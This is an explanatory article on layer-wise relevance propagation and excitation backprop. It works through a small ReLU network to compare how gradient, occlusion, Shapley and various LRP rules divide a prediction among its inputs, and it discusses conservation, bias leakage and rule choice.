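# Layer-wise relevance propagation and excitation backprop

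## What it means to divide a prediction among its inputs

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains a single prediction of a neural network. It starts from the score that the network computed for some class and carries that score backwards, layer by layer, to give each pixel of an image or token of a text (a word or piece of a word) a number that is its share of the score. Excitation backprop, which appeared a year later, performs nearly the same arithmetic but treats the numbers as the probabilities that each neuron will win a competition that runs from the output down to the input. Both methods produce an attribution map, also called a heatmap because researchers usually display it as colours laid over the image. Both work on a trained network and leave it unchanged.

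### The network and its score

A feedforward neural network is a chain of layers, each made up of simple units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products, adds its own constant (the bias) and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the total. In most of the work on these two methods, that function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps a positive total and replaces a negative one with zero. The result is the neuron's activation, which becomes an input to the next layer. The contribution of neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ is the product of $i$'s activation and its weight into $j$, written $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$. LRP's calculations rely mainly on these products.

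The last layer of a classifier computes one score per class, called the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Explanations usually start from the logit, and Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) give a reason in *Not Just a Black Box*. Suppose the output is a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1) applied to $x_1 + x_2$. Raising $x_1$ from 0 to 100 while $x_2 = 0$ increases the output from 0.5 to almost 1, so $x_1$ gets credit for 0.5. If $x_2$ is then raised to 100 as well, the output barely changes. The two inputs now share the same 0.5, and the credit for $x_1$ drops to 0.25 even though $x_1$ is still 100. Measured on the sum before the sigmoid, its contribution is 100 in both cases. A drawback of using the logit is that an input can raise every class's logit by the same amount without changing the probabilities, so a map for one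 logit can give a large share to an input that did not favor that class over the others.

A network small enough for pencil and paper shows where the difficulty of dividing a score lies. It has two inputs, $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$, two hidden neurons, one output and no biases:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) = 3$$

$$h_2 = \text{ReLU}(2x_1 - 3x_2) = 1$$

$$f = 2h_1 - 2h_2 = 4$$

Dividing the prediction means deciding how much of the 4 is due to $x_1$ and how much to $x_2$. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) ask the same question about image classifiers in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. They seek a relevance $R_d$ for each pixel $d$ such that the relevances add up, at least approximately, to $f(x)$. A positive $R_d$ is meant to indicate evidence for the class, and a negative one evidence against it.

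The sign of $x_2$'s contribution, at least, seems clear. It raises the hidden neuron that increases the output, $h_1$, and lowers the one that decreases it, $h_2$. But $x_1$ raises both hidden neurons, so it increases the output through $h_1$ and decreases it through $h_2$.

### Sensitivity and location are different questions

The gradient of the network lists the rates at which the output changes when each input changes a little. Here it is −2 for $x_1$ and 8 for $x_2$, so near the present values, a small increase in $x_1$ lowers the output by twice that amount. Any deep-learning library can compute the gradient in one backward pass, but Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) distinguish it from an explanation in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*. In their example of a network that detects cars, the gradient is used to answer "what makes this image more/less a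 car?", while an explanation should show what makes it a car. Sensitivity analysis usually squares the gradient, which gives 4 and 64 in the small network. Those numbers add up to 68, the squared length of the gradient, and have no particular relation to the score of 4.

The difference is visible in pictures too. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) shows a photograph of a scooter in which sensitivity analysis marks stretches of empty street. These marks are correct as a measure of sensitivity, because painting motorbike-like shapes onto the street would raise the scooter score. But the empty street is not what made the score high.

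In *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) asked instead where the object is in the image. They wanted a classifier trained only on whole-image labels to locate the object, and they counted a map as correct if its highest point fell on the object. The evidence for a label often coincides with the object, but not always. In one of their examples, the map for the tag "couple" covers two adults, while the map for "father" sits mostly on the child. Zhang and colleagues take this as a clue to what the classifier had learned about fathers. In another example, which they list as a failure, the map lands on a faucet because faucets and sinks so often appear together. This is a localisation failure, but the map may still correctly show what raised the score.

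Relevance can also measure how much a prediction depends on an object's surroundings. Samek and colleagues report a comparison of the relevance inside and outside the box that marks the object, using a photograph collection with 20 object categories. Most of the relevance lay inside the box for aeroplanes and sheep, but the surroundings contributed much more for chairs and sofas. A method meant only to locate the chair would treat the relevance outside the box as noise.

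### One layer, then two

There is a natural way to divide a prediction among its inputs when the model has no hidden layer. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a model that predicts the value of two investments after ten years, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. If someone invests 100,000 dollars in the first and 1,000 in the second, the total after ten years is 115,000 dollars, of which 105,000 come from the first investment and 10,000 from the second. The gradient ranks the investments in the opposite order, because its values are 1.05 for the first and 10 for the second. Both rankings are correct, since the gradient measures the return on an additional dollar and the division measures how much each investment contributed to the total.

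A linear model's output is already a sum of weights times inputs, so each input's share is its own term in that sum. Setting one input to zero changes the output by exactly that input's term, whatever values the other inputs have. Samek and colleagues argued for using this product rather than the weight alone because an input then gets a large share only if it is present and the model responds to it.

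Even here, the division depends on what counts as zero. If $x_1$ is a temperature, rewriting the model from Celsius to kelvin changes the term for $x_1$, but the bias changes by the opposite amount, so every prediction stays the same. Zero is a fairly reasonable baseline for pixels and investments, but it may not be for other inputs.

With a hidden layer of ReLUs there is no longer a ready-made sum to read. The obvious way to carry the linear answer over is to put the gradient where the weight was. This is gradient times input, which Shrikumar and colleagues proposed as an improvement on plain gradient maps:

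$$R_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

Both hidden neurons in the small network are active, so near the present input the ReLUs pass their inputs through unchanged and the output is $2(x_1 + x_2) - 2(2x_1 - 3x_2) = -2x_1 + 8x_2$. Multiplying each input by its coefficient gives $x_1$ a share of $2 \times (-2) = -4$ and $x_2$ a share of $1 \times 8 = +8$, which sum to the output, 4. Montavon and colleagues show that the products always add up to the output in a ReLU network without biases, because scaling the whole input by a positive factor scales the output by the same factor. This can fail when the network has biases. Shrikumar and colleagues give a tiny network with an output of 0.1 whose only ReLU is inactive, so both inputs have a gradient of zero. Both therefore get a share of zero, even though together they changed the output from 0.5, its value when both inputs are zero,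 to 0.1.

Shrikumar and colleagues also interpret the product as a first-order estimate of how much the output would fall if the input were set to zero. In the small network, setting $x_2$ to zero gives $h_1 = 2$, $h_2 = 4$ and $f = -4$, a loss of 8, as estimated. For $x_1$ the estimate is a loss of −4, so the output should rise to 8. But setting $x_1$ to zero lowers $h_1$ to 1, $h_2$ to 0, and the output to 2.

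The kink in the ReLU causes the problem. As $x_1$ decreases from 2, the output first rises, reaching 5 at $x_1 = 1.5$. Then $h_2$ reaches zero and stays there, so only $h_1$ keeps changing, and the output falls as $x_1$ continues to 0. Reducing $x_1$ slightly therefore raises the score, but reducing it to zero lowers the score below its original value. Whether $x_1$ is evidence for or against the class depends on which of these changes one cares about.

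Occlusion removes one input at a time and measures how the output changes. It gives $x_1$ a share of +2 and $x_2$ a share of +8, which add up to 10, not the correct sum. Shapley values, which come from game theory, restore the correct sum by averaging each input's effect over the orders in which the inputs can arrive. Starting from zeros, $x_1$ changes the output by −4 if it comes first and by +2 if it comes after $x_2$, so its share is the average, −1. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) describes Shapley values among the theoretical foundations of the field.

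| Way of dividing the output of 4 | Share of x1 | Share of x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | −4 | +8 | 4 |
| Occlusion, one input at a time | +2 | +8 | 10 |
| Shapley values, baseline zero | −1 | +5 | 4 |

All of these rows are correct. Removing $x_1$ lowers the output by 2, removing $x_2$ lowers it by 8 and removing both lowers it by 4. No pair of shares can match all three effects, because one number per input cannot represent what the inputs do jointly. Ancona and colleagues prove a general version of this for gradient times input, occlusion and three other methods, including one form of LRP. The shares match the effect of removal for every possible group of inputs only when the model behaves linearly, and in that case all five methods agree.

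The problem can arise in a single neuron. *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (Dejl, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron that estimates the risk of a heart attack as $\text{ReLU}(0.9\,x_1 - x_2)$, where $x_1$ stands for chest pain and $x_2$ for pain that gets worse with breathing. When both are 1, the total is −0.1, which the ReLU turns into 0, and gradient times input gives both symptoms a share of zero. But without $x_2$ the output would have been 0.9. Shares of +0.9 and −0.9 would also add up to zero and would tell a doctor more, so shares can have the correct sum without being informative. Dejl and colleagues found that, by their own definition of a conflict, an average of 49% of the neurons in the multilayer perceptrons (plain feedforward networks) they examined took part in conflicts that gradient-based methods miss.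 They propose a method that keeps positive and negative influences apart, but concede that a single list of scores often cannot capture every conflict between inputs.

LRP deals with the ambiguity by making a separate division at every neuron instead of dividing the whole function at once. The input to each ReLU is a sum of contributions, so the linear case offers some guidance on how to divide it. We still have to choose a rule for how the neurons in each layer pass relevance down. In a ReLU network, the simplest such rule gives the same result as gradient times input, while other rules give quite different maps.

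### Origins and present use

Bach and colleagues published LRP in the journal PLOS ONE in July 2015. They argued that a classifier's yes or no is of limited use to an expert who wants to know where something is or how it is structured. They applied LRP to both neural networks and bag-of-words classifiers. A bag-of-words classifier gathers features from many small patches of an image, pools them into one summary and classifies the summary, and such classifiers were then still among the top entries in image-recognition contests. The team tested LRP on photographs, synthetic shapes and handwritten digits, and on a ready-made network for the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet contest. Montavon and colleagues credit Landecker and colleagues with having already passed predictions backwards through hierarchical networks in 2013.

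Excitation backprop came from Boston University and Adobe Research. Zhang and colleagues based it on Selective Tuning, a model of human visual attention in which a winner-take-all process runs down through the layers and marks each neuron as selected or not. They replaced this deterministic selection with random sampling, which yields a graded map, and compared their method with LRP in their experiments. Within months, Samek and colleagues (2016) pointed out that its formula matches one of LRP's rules when activations are not negative. By then researchers had taken LRP beyond object recognition and applied it to text documents, faces and recordings of brain activity.

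More recently, in *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, Allouche and Keshet (2026) used a version of LRP adapted to transformers to measure how much language models rely on image and audio tokens when they answer. They then shifted that reliance during generation, which raised one model's accuracy on a test for hallucinated objects from about 80% to 88%. In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) also used LRP to find neurons that matter for one language in a multilingual model. Masking the neurons they picked for Vietnamese cut accuracy on a Vietnamese benchmark from 37% to 22%, but accuracy on an English benchmark also fell, from 46% to 35%.

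## Relevance conservation: what it requires and what it leaves open

Bach and colleagues require the relevance a neuron passes to its inputs to add up to the relevance it received, whatever rule it uses to distribute it. They call this a conservation law. It is easy to state and prove, but it restricts the final map much less than one might expect.

### Messages between neurons

The backward pass starts by giving the output neuron a relevance equal to the score $f(x)$. Each neuron $j$ then sends a message $R_{i \leftarrow j}$ to every neuron $i$ that feeds into it. A message is a number, possibly negative, and it runs along the same connection as the activation did, in the opposite direction. A neuron's relevance is the sum of the messages it receives from the layer above:

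$$R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}$$

The messages that a neuron sends down must in turn add up to its own relevance:

$$\sum_i R_{i \leftarrow j} = R_j$$

In the small network, the output starts with a relevance of 4. Suppose it sends 6 to $h_1$ and −2 to $h_2$, their contributions to the score. Then $h_1$ could send 4 to $x_1$ and 2 to $x_2$, while $h_2$ could send −8 to $x_1$ and 6 to $x_2$. Each hidden neuron has passed on exactly what it received, and $x_1$ ends up with −4 and $x_2$ with 8.

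These two equations give every layer the same total. To see this, add up the relevance of all neurons $j$ in one layer, replace each $R_j$ with the messages that $j$ sends, and group the messages by receiver instead of sender:

$$\sum_j R_j = \sum_j \sum_i R_{i \leftarrow j} = \sum_i \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j} = \sum_i R_i$$

The total relevance at the top is $f(x)$, so the total one layer down is also $f(x)$, and the same step repeats down to the pixels. The proof does not use the activation function. Bach and colleagues point out that relevance can therefore pass through neurons whose function has jumps or no derivative, where a gradient method would have trouble. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020) extends the proof to networks that score how similar two inputs are. It assigns relevance to pairs of features, one from each input, and in a ReLU network without biases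 these relevance scores add up to the similarity score.

### One score, many maps

Bach and colleagues stress that they define LRP as a set of constraints rather than an algorithm, so methods that give different results can all satisfy it. The small network has six connections and therefore six unknown messages, but only three equations restrict them, one each for the output, $h_1$ and $h_2$. A fully connected layer with 1,000 neurons on each side has a million unknown messages and 1,000 equations.

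The founding paper contains its own counterexample, a classifier with no hidden layer whose score is a bias plus one term per input, $f(x) = b + \sum_d t_d$. Suppose each input gets a part of the score in proportion to the size of its term, regardless of sign:

$$R_d = f(x)\,\frac{|t_d|}{\sum_{d'} |t_{d'}|}$$

The fractions add up to one, so the relevances add up to $f(x)$ exactly, bias included. But no input can get a relevance whose sign is opposite to that of $f(x)$, so when the score is positive, the map contains no evidence against the class, even from inputs that lowered the score. In the top layer of the small network, for example, $h_1$ adds 6 to the output and $h_2$ subtracts 2. The formula gives them relevances of 3 and 1, so the neuron that lowered the score gets credit for a quarter of it.

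Here are four ways of dividing relevance in the small network, all of which satisfy both message equations:

| How each neuron divides its relevance | h1 | h2 | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the contributions | 6 | −2 | −4 | +8 |
| In proportion to their absolute size | 3 | 1 | +2.57 | +1.43 |
| In equal halves | 2 | 2 | +2 | +2 |
| Everything to the first input | 4 | 0 | +4 | 0 |

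Proportional division, now known as LRP-0, makes $x_1$ evidence against the class, whereas giving all the relevance to $x_1$ makes it the only evidence for the class. Both rules conserve relevance, because the total is 4 in each layer.

Conservation at every neuron puts almost no limit on the final map. The inputs can receive any shares that add up to $f(x)$, as long as an input with no path to the output gets zero. Each share can be sent from the output to its input along a path of connections. Every neuron on the way passes on what it receives, and the shares leaving the output add up to $f(x)$. For example, the Shapley values of −1 and 5 result if the output sends 4 to $h_1$, which sends −1 to $x_1$ and 5 to $x_2$. This argument doesn't depend on the weights, so two networks with the same connections and the same score allow exactly the same maps, even if one relies on the dog in the picture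 and the other on the grass behind it.

Further constraints could narrow the choice, and Bach and colleagues suggest one as an option. Where a neuron $j$ has positive relevance and its contributions have a positive sum, a larger positive contribution should never earn a smaller message:

$$0 < z_{ij} < z_{i'j} \;\Rightarrow\; R_{i \leftarrow j} \le R_{i' \leftarrow j}$$

Bach and colleagues' own formulas for neural networks obey this constraint, but so does division by absolute size, because a positive contribution equals its absolute size. Equal division also obeys it, since the constraint allows ties. The counterexample fails on negative contributions, which the constraint doesn't cover. The requirement that each relevance have the same sign as the evidence it represents does rule the counterexample out. Bach and colleagues call this requirement a basic constraint on their work, but they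 chose not to include a sign condition for each neuron in the definition.

Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, required maps to be positive as well as conservative, and called such maps consistent. If the score is zero, a consistent map must give every pixel zero, whereas a map with both signs could show large positive and negative amounts that cancel. Requiring positive maps assumes that no pixel is evidence against the object's presence. Even then, two absurd maps meet both requirements. One spreads the score evenly over all the pixels of every image, and the other gives it all to the first pixel. Montavon and colleagues concluded that nobody can, in practice, write down every property a meaningful map should have, so the rest have to come from the choice of algorithm.

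### The comparison with electric current

In their 2017 tutorial, Montavon and colleagues compare relevance to current injected at one end of a circuit and measured at the others. Under Kirchhoff's current law, the current flowing into a junction equals the current flowing out. This holds at each junction and therefore for the whole circuit, as in the proof above. Samek and colleagues also use this comparison, as do Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019) in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, a study of networks that read a sequence step by step and store information in memory cells.

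But the current law doesn't determine the currents in a circuit either. If 4 amperes reach a junction with two wires leading away from it, the law allows 2 and 2, 3 and 1, or even 10 and −6. *Operator theory of electrical resistance networks* (2008) says the law "is blind to conductances", which measure how easily each wire carries current. Ohm's law includes them, since it sets the current through a wire equal to its conductance times the voltage difference between its ends. Kirchhoff's voltage law requires these differences to come from a single voltage at each junction. According to *A Compositional Framework for Passive Linear Networks* (2015), the three laws together determine exactly one set of currents for any given terminal voltages.

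LRP's definition has a counterpart to Kirchhoff's current law, but not to Kirchhoff's voltage law or Ohm's law, which help determine how current divides in a circuit. LRP needs a propagation rule to determine how relevance is divided. People choose that rule, whereas a wire's conductance is a physical property.

The contributions $z_{ij}$ cannot always serve as conductances, because they can be negative, unlike the conductance of an ordinary resistor. When several resistors lead from one junction to points at the same voltage, their currents all run in the same direction, so none carries more than arrived. Under proportional division, however, $h_2$ receives −2 and sends −8 to one input and 6 to the other. An engineer can also check a predicted split of current by putting an ammeter on each wire, whereas a pixel's relevance is whatever value the rule produces and cannot be measured independently.

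### Conservation at neurons, at layers and at the input

The word "conservation" covers requirements of different strength. Bach and colleagues first require equal totals in every layer, then adopt the message equations, which they describe as stricter because they apply to each neuron. Outside LRP, the more common requirement is only that the inputs' shares have the correct sum, a property called completeness. Sarpong and Commey (2026) call this sum the closest thing the field has to a universal target in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods. They define it relative to a reference input, such as a black image, so the shares must add up to the difference between the input's score and the reference's score. If the reference's score is zero, this is the same total that LRP distributes.

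Conservation at every neuron implies equal totals in every layer, which implies completeness, but neither converse holds. Suppose that $h_1$ and $h_2$ have relevances of 6 and −2, but $h_1$ passes on 5 and $h_2$ passes on −1. Neither neuron conserves relevance, yet the inputs still receive the correct total of 4. Shapley values for the inputs are complete without assigning any values to the hidden neurons. Conductance, another method in the survey, does assign a value to each hidden neuron. It adds up the part of the output's change that passes through that neuron as the input moves from the reference to its actual value. The values in each layer have the correct sum, although the method defines no messages between layers.

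Completeness alone allows pooling. The sum of the relevance over a pixel's three colour channels, or over all the pixels inside a box, is still a part of the score, and the comparison of relevance inside and outside an object's box relies on this. The message equations also allow what Montavon and colleagues call filtering, which keeps only the relevance that flows through a particular neuron. Under proportional division, $x_1$ receives 4 through $h_1$ and −8 through $h_2$, for a total of −4, and $x_2$ receives 2 and 6, for a total of 8. The filtered map for $h_2$ is therefore −8 and 6, which sums to −2, the relevance of $h_2$. The Shapley values have no such breakdown until someone chooses messages for them, and a different choice would give a different breakdown.

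### Where relevance leaks

Most networks have biases, and a bias takes part in the sum that a neuron computes without being one of its inputs. Let $z_j$ be that sum, bias $b_j$ included. If neuron $j$ sends each input the fraction $z_{ij}/z_j$ of its relevance, its messages add up to

$$\sum_i R_{i \leftarrow j} = R_j \left(1 - \frac{b_j}{z_j}\right)$$

Suppose $h_1$ in the small network had a bias of 1. Its activation would be 4 instead of 3, and the score would be 6. Its relevance would be 8, of which $x_1$ would get 4, $x_2$ would get 2 and the bias would get the other 2. The messages from $h_2$ would not change, so the inputs would again get −4 and 8, which add up to 4, although the score is 6. With a bias of −1, the score would be 2 and the inputs would still get −4 and 8, which add up to twice the score. Bach and colleagues describe the bias as absorbing or injecting relevance.

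Arras and colleagues treat the bias as an extra neuron whose activation is always 1. It receives a share of the relevance like any other neuron, but keeps it because it has no inputs of its own. Every ordinary neuron still passes on exactly what it received, so the total is conserved if the bias neurons are counted, but their share never reaches the pixels.

One option is to count that part separately. FullGrad, a gradient method that Sarpong and Commey describe, adds the biases' contributions to those of the inputs and so recovers the full score. Another option, which Bach and colleagues mention, is to spread the bias's relevance over the inputs. In their linear example, they give each of the $V$ inputs its own term plus an equal part of the bias, $R_d = t_d + b/V$. This restores the sum, but an input whose term is zero now gets relevance, and nothing in the network makes equal parts a better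 choice than any other split. With the bias of 1 on $h_1$, equal spreading changes the map from −4 and 8 to −3 and 9, which add up to 6.

Relevance is also lost through constants that keep the arithmetic stable. If a neuron's contributions are 100 and −99.9, their sum is 0.1, and dividing a relevance of 1 in proportion gives messages of 1,000 and −999. To prevent such large messages, Bach and colleagues move the denominator away from zero by a small constant. Adding 0.1 reduces the messages to 500 and −499.5, but these add up to 0.5, so half of the relevance is lost. A very large constant would absorb nearly all of it. This loss can be desirable. Arras and colleagues note that the constant absorbs relevance where contributions are weak or contradictory, and that a large one tends to leave only the most salient parts of the explanation.

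Relevance is conserved exactly only if the propagation rule loses none of it and biases contribute nothing. The second condition can be met by training the network with all biases at zero. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* states these conditions in a footnote. Sarpong and Commey omit them when they describe LRP as conserving, and hence complete, by construction. Layers that multiply two signals can also break conservation, for separate reasons.

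A relevance map that loses some of the score isn't necessarily worse than one that conserves all of it. Dividing the score by the absolute size of each contribution conserves all of it, including the bias, but shows evidence against the class as evidence for it. Dividing it in proportion to the signed contributions loses the bias's share, but in a linear model with a positive score it gives each input the correct sign.

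### From a correct sum to an explanation

People sometimes treat conservation as a reason to trust a map, reasoning that a map that sums to the output explains it. Arras and colleagues come close to this when they write that conservation lets one read each value as the share an input contributed. *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet* (2024), which adapts LRP to image networks with connections that skip layers, makes the converse claim that an explanation method is valid only if the contributions of all inputs add up to the model's output.

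The ResNet study tested whether the sum is correct by plotting, for 100 ImageNet images, the total relevance at several layers against the probability that the network gave to the class. All the points lay on the line where the two are equal, which is good evidence that the implementation loses no relevance between those layers. But an implementation in which each neuron divided its relevance equally among its inputs would have produced the same plot.

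The output is not obviously the right total to divide. Bach and colleagues assume a classifier whose score is positive when the object is present and negative when it is absent, so zero is the point of greatest uncertainty and the map accounts for the score's distance from it. If the output is a probability, they subtract 0.5. In their work on positive maps, Montavon and colleagues instead take zero to mean that the object is absent. For a probability of 0.5, the pixels would therefore share a total of 0 under the first convention and 0.5 under the second. Logits in a network with many classes have no natural zero. Adding 10 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but adds 10 units of relevance to distribute. A map can conserve any of these totals perfectly, so conservation can't be used to choose between them.

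The weakest step is inferring correct shares from a correct total. Sarpong and Commey show that this inference can fail even for methods with a strong mathematical basis. For example, integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference to the input. For the function $x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1), it gives each input ½ if the reference is (0, 0), but gives $x_1$ 0 and $x_2$ 1 if the reference is (1, 0). Both divisions add up to 1, and each correctly divides the change from its own reference. The survey also notes that some LRP rules can give relevance to an input on which the function does not depend.

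Relevance values are hard to read as shares of the score when some of them are negative. Montavon and colleagues suggest that a pie chart can show a division among a few inputs, which works if all the values are positive. Under proportional division, however, the inputs of the small network get −100% and 200% of the score, which still add up to 100%.

A method that conserves relevance can't turn a small score into a large total or drop half of a large one. If the network has no biases and the rule no stabilising constant, a wrong total points to a mistake in the code or to a layer that the rule doesn't handle. The sum is therefore a useful check, but not every valid explanation has to pass it. Occlusion gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ values of 2 and 8, which add up to 10 although the score is 4. Each value is exactly how much the score falls when that input is set to zero, so occlusion is better than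 a conserving map for measuring the effect of blacking out a single pixel.

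## Rules for layers that compute weighted sums

Dense and convolutional layers do most of the computation in an image classifier. Each neuron in a dense layer takes input from every neuron in the layer below. A neuron in a convolutional layer takes input only from a small patch, and it shares its weights with the neurons at other positions. Both kinds of neuron compute a weighted sum before the ReLU:

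$$z_j = \sum_i z_{ij} + b_j, \qquad z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$$

The same propagation rules therefore work for both kinds of layer. The rules differ only in the fraction of its relevance that neuron $j$ sends to each input $i$. Bach and colleagues proposed LRP-0, the epsilon rule and the alpha-beta rule in 2015. The gamma rule comes from a later overview, *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Montavon, Binder and colleagues, 2019).

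### LRP-0 and contributions that nearly cancel

LRP-0 is the proportional division that gave −4 and 8 in the small network:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j$$

Bach and colleagues warn that the messages have no upper limit when $z_j$ is small. If $x_2$ in the small network rises from 1 to 1.33, the two contributions to $h_2$ are 4 and −3.99, so its activation is only 0.01 and the score is 6.64. The relevance of $h_2$ is just −0.02, but dividing by 0.01 turns it into messages of −8 and 7.98, and the map is −4 for $x_1$ and 10.64 for $x_2$. Raising $x_2$ by another 0.01, which is less than 1%, switches $h_2$ off and removes its messages. The score hardly moves, from 6.64 to 6.68, but the map becomes 4 for $x_1$ and 2.68 for $x_2$, so $x_1$ changes from evidence against the class to equally strong evidence for it.

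The messages stayed moderate in this example because the relevance of $h_2$ was about as small as its activation. That always happens in a ReLU network that uses LRP-0 in every layer, because the map then equals gradient times input and the gradient is finite. The danger Bach and colleagues describe arises when the layer above uses a different rule. For example, under one setting of the alpha-beta rule, $h_2$ would receive −6.64 instead of −0.02, although its activation is only 0.01. LRP-0 would then send −2,656 to $x_1$ and 2,649 to $x_2$.

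A deep network has very many neurons that can switch on or off this way. In their review, Samek and colleagues followed the "barbell" score of VGG-16, a widely used 16-layer image classifier, through consecutive video frames of an athlete lifting a weight. The gradient changed much faster than the score did. An LRP-0 map contains that gradient as a factor, so the map flickers too.

### The epsilon rule

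The epsilon rule adds a constant to the denominator:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j$$

The constant takes the sign of $z_j$ (positive if $z_j$ is zero), so it always moves the denominator away from zero. Compared with LRP-0, it shrinks each message by the factor

$$\frac{|z_j|}{|z_j| + \varepsilon}$$

which is close to 1 for neurons with a large sum and close to 0 for neurons whose contributions nearly cancel.

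With $\varepsilon = 1$, the factor is 4/5 at the output of the small network, 3/4 at $h_1$ and 1/2 at $h_2$. The output sends 4.8 to $h_1$ and −1.6 to $h_2$. Then $h_1$ sends 2.4 to $x_1$ and 1.2 to $x_2$, while $h_2$ sends them −3.2 and 2.4, so $x_1$ ends up with −0.8 and $x_2$ with 3.6. These add up to 2.8, so the constant absorbed a net 1.2 of the 4. It absorbed 0.8 at the output, 1.2 at $h_1$ and −0.8 at $h_2$, and the negative amount raised the total.

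The jump near $x_2 = 1.33$ almost disappears. As $x_2$ moves from 1.33 to 1.34, the relevance of $x_1$ goes from 2.60 to 2.68 and that of $x_2$ from 1.85 to 1.79. An activation of 0.01 gives $h_2$ a factor of about 0.01, so switching $h_2$ off changes very little.

Bach and colleagues tried $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 100$ on their ImageNet classifier. The small constant gave the finest detail and the most negative relevance, and the large one gave coarser maps with less negative relevance. They argue that a neuron with a small sum often has large contributions of both signs, so it sends out a lot of negative relevance, and that the constant dampens the relevance from these neurons most. They call this a qualitative argument and checked it on only a few images.

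The effect of a value such as $\varepsilon = 1$ depends on how large the sums are. Multiplying all the weights into the hidden neurons of the small network by 10 and dividing the weights out of them by 10 leaves the output the same for every input, but the epsilon rule now gives −2.72 and 5.91 instead of −0.8 and 3.6. Montavon's *Tutorial* (2016), an online guide to programming LRP, avoids this by setting the constant to a fraction of the root mean square of the layer's sums, 0.1 for a digit classifier and 0.25 for VGG-16. Rescaling the layer then changes the constant by the same factor and leaves the map unchanged.

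### Favouring positive contributions

The z-plus rule ignores negative contributions altogether. With $z^+ = \max(0, z)$, it is

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^+}\, R_j$$

The terms in the denominator all have the same sign and can't cancel, so no message is larger than the relevance it came from. A positive score also produces a map with no negative values.

In the small network, $h_1$ makes the only positive contribution to the output, so it receives all 4 units of relevance and $h_2$ receives none. The inputs contribute 2 and 1 to $h_1$, so they receive 2.67 and 1.33 of those units.

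This ranks $x_1$ above $x_2$, whereas LRP-0, occlusion and Shapley values all rank $x_2$ well above $x_1$. The order reverses because the rule drops $h_2$, the neuron through which $x_1$ lowers the score by 8 and $x_2$ raises it by 6. The map then depends only on $h_1$, which adds the two inputs, and $x_1$ is twice as large as $x_2$. In larger networks, the same omission can make the maps for different classes look alike.

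The gamma rule is a compromise between LRP-0 and z-plus. It keeps the negative contributions but enlarges the positive weights, with $w^+ = \max(0, w)$:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{a_i\,(w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+)}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'}\,(w_{i'j} + \gamma w_{i'j}^+)}\, R_j$$

Any bias is added to the sum in the denominator, and the rule enlarges it too if it is positive. At $\gamma = 0$ the rule is LRP-0. Samek, Arras and colleagues note in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* that the rule approaches z-plus as $\gamma$ grows.

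With $\gamma = 1$, the rule doubles every positive weight. The contributions to the output become 12 and −2, so $h_1$ receives a relevance of 4.8 and $h_2$ receives −0.8. The contributions to $h_1$ become 4 and 2, so $h_1$ passes 3.2 and 1.6 to the inputs. The contributions to $h_2$ become 8 and −3, so $h_2$ passes −1.28 and 0.48. The inputs' total relevances are 1.92 and 2.08.

| Rule, used in both layers | h1 | h2 | x1 | x2 | Sum of x1 and x2 |
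|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 6 | −2 | −4 | +8 | 4 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 4.8 | −1.6 | −0.8 | +3.6 | 2.8 |
| Gamma, γ = 0.25 | 5.45 | −1.45 | 0 | +4 | 4 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 4.8 | −0.8 | +1.92 | +2.08 | 4 |
| z-plus | 4 | 0 | +2.67 | +1.33 | 4 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 8 | −4 | +2.67 | +9.33 | 12 |

The relevance of $x_1$ is therefore negative when $\gamma$ is below 0.25, zero at 0.25 and positive above that. The order of the two inputs by relevance changes at a $\gamma$ of about 1.1. Montavon uses 0.25 for the lower layers of VGG-16 and 0.1 for a layer of the digit classifier. With 0.1, the small network would give relevances of −1.64 and 5.64. Nothing in the network determines which value is right, and people choose $\gamma$ based on the maps it gives.

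The gamma rule also limits how large the relevance shares can get when a neuron's positive contributions only slightly outweigh its negative ones, whereas LRP-0 sets no limit. If a neuron has no bias, and its positive contributions add up to $P$ and its negative ones to $-N$, with $P$ greater than $N$, the denominator is $(1+\gamma)P - N$, which is more than $\gamma P$. The positive shares therefore add up to less than $(1+\gamma)/\gamma$, however close $N$ is to $P$. At $\gamma = 0.25$, the positive shares total less than five times the neuron's own relevance, and the negative shares that offset them total less than four times.

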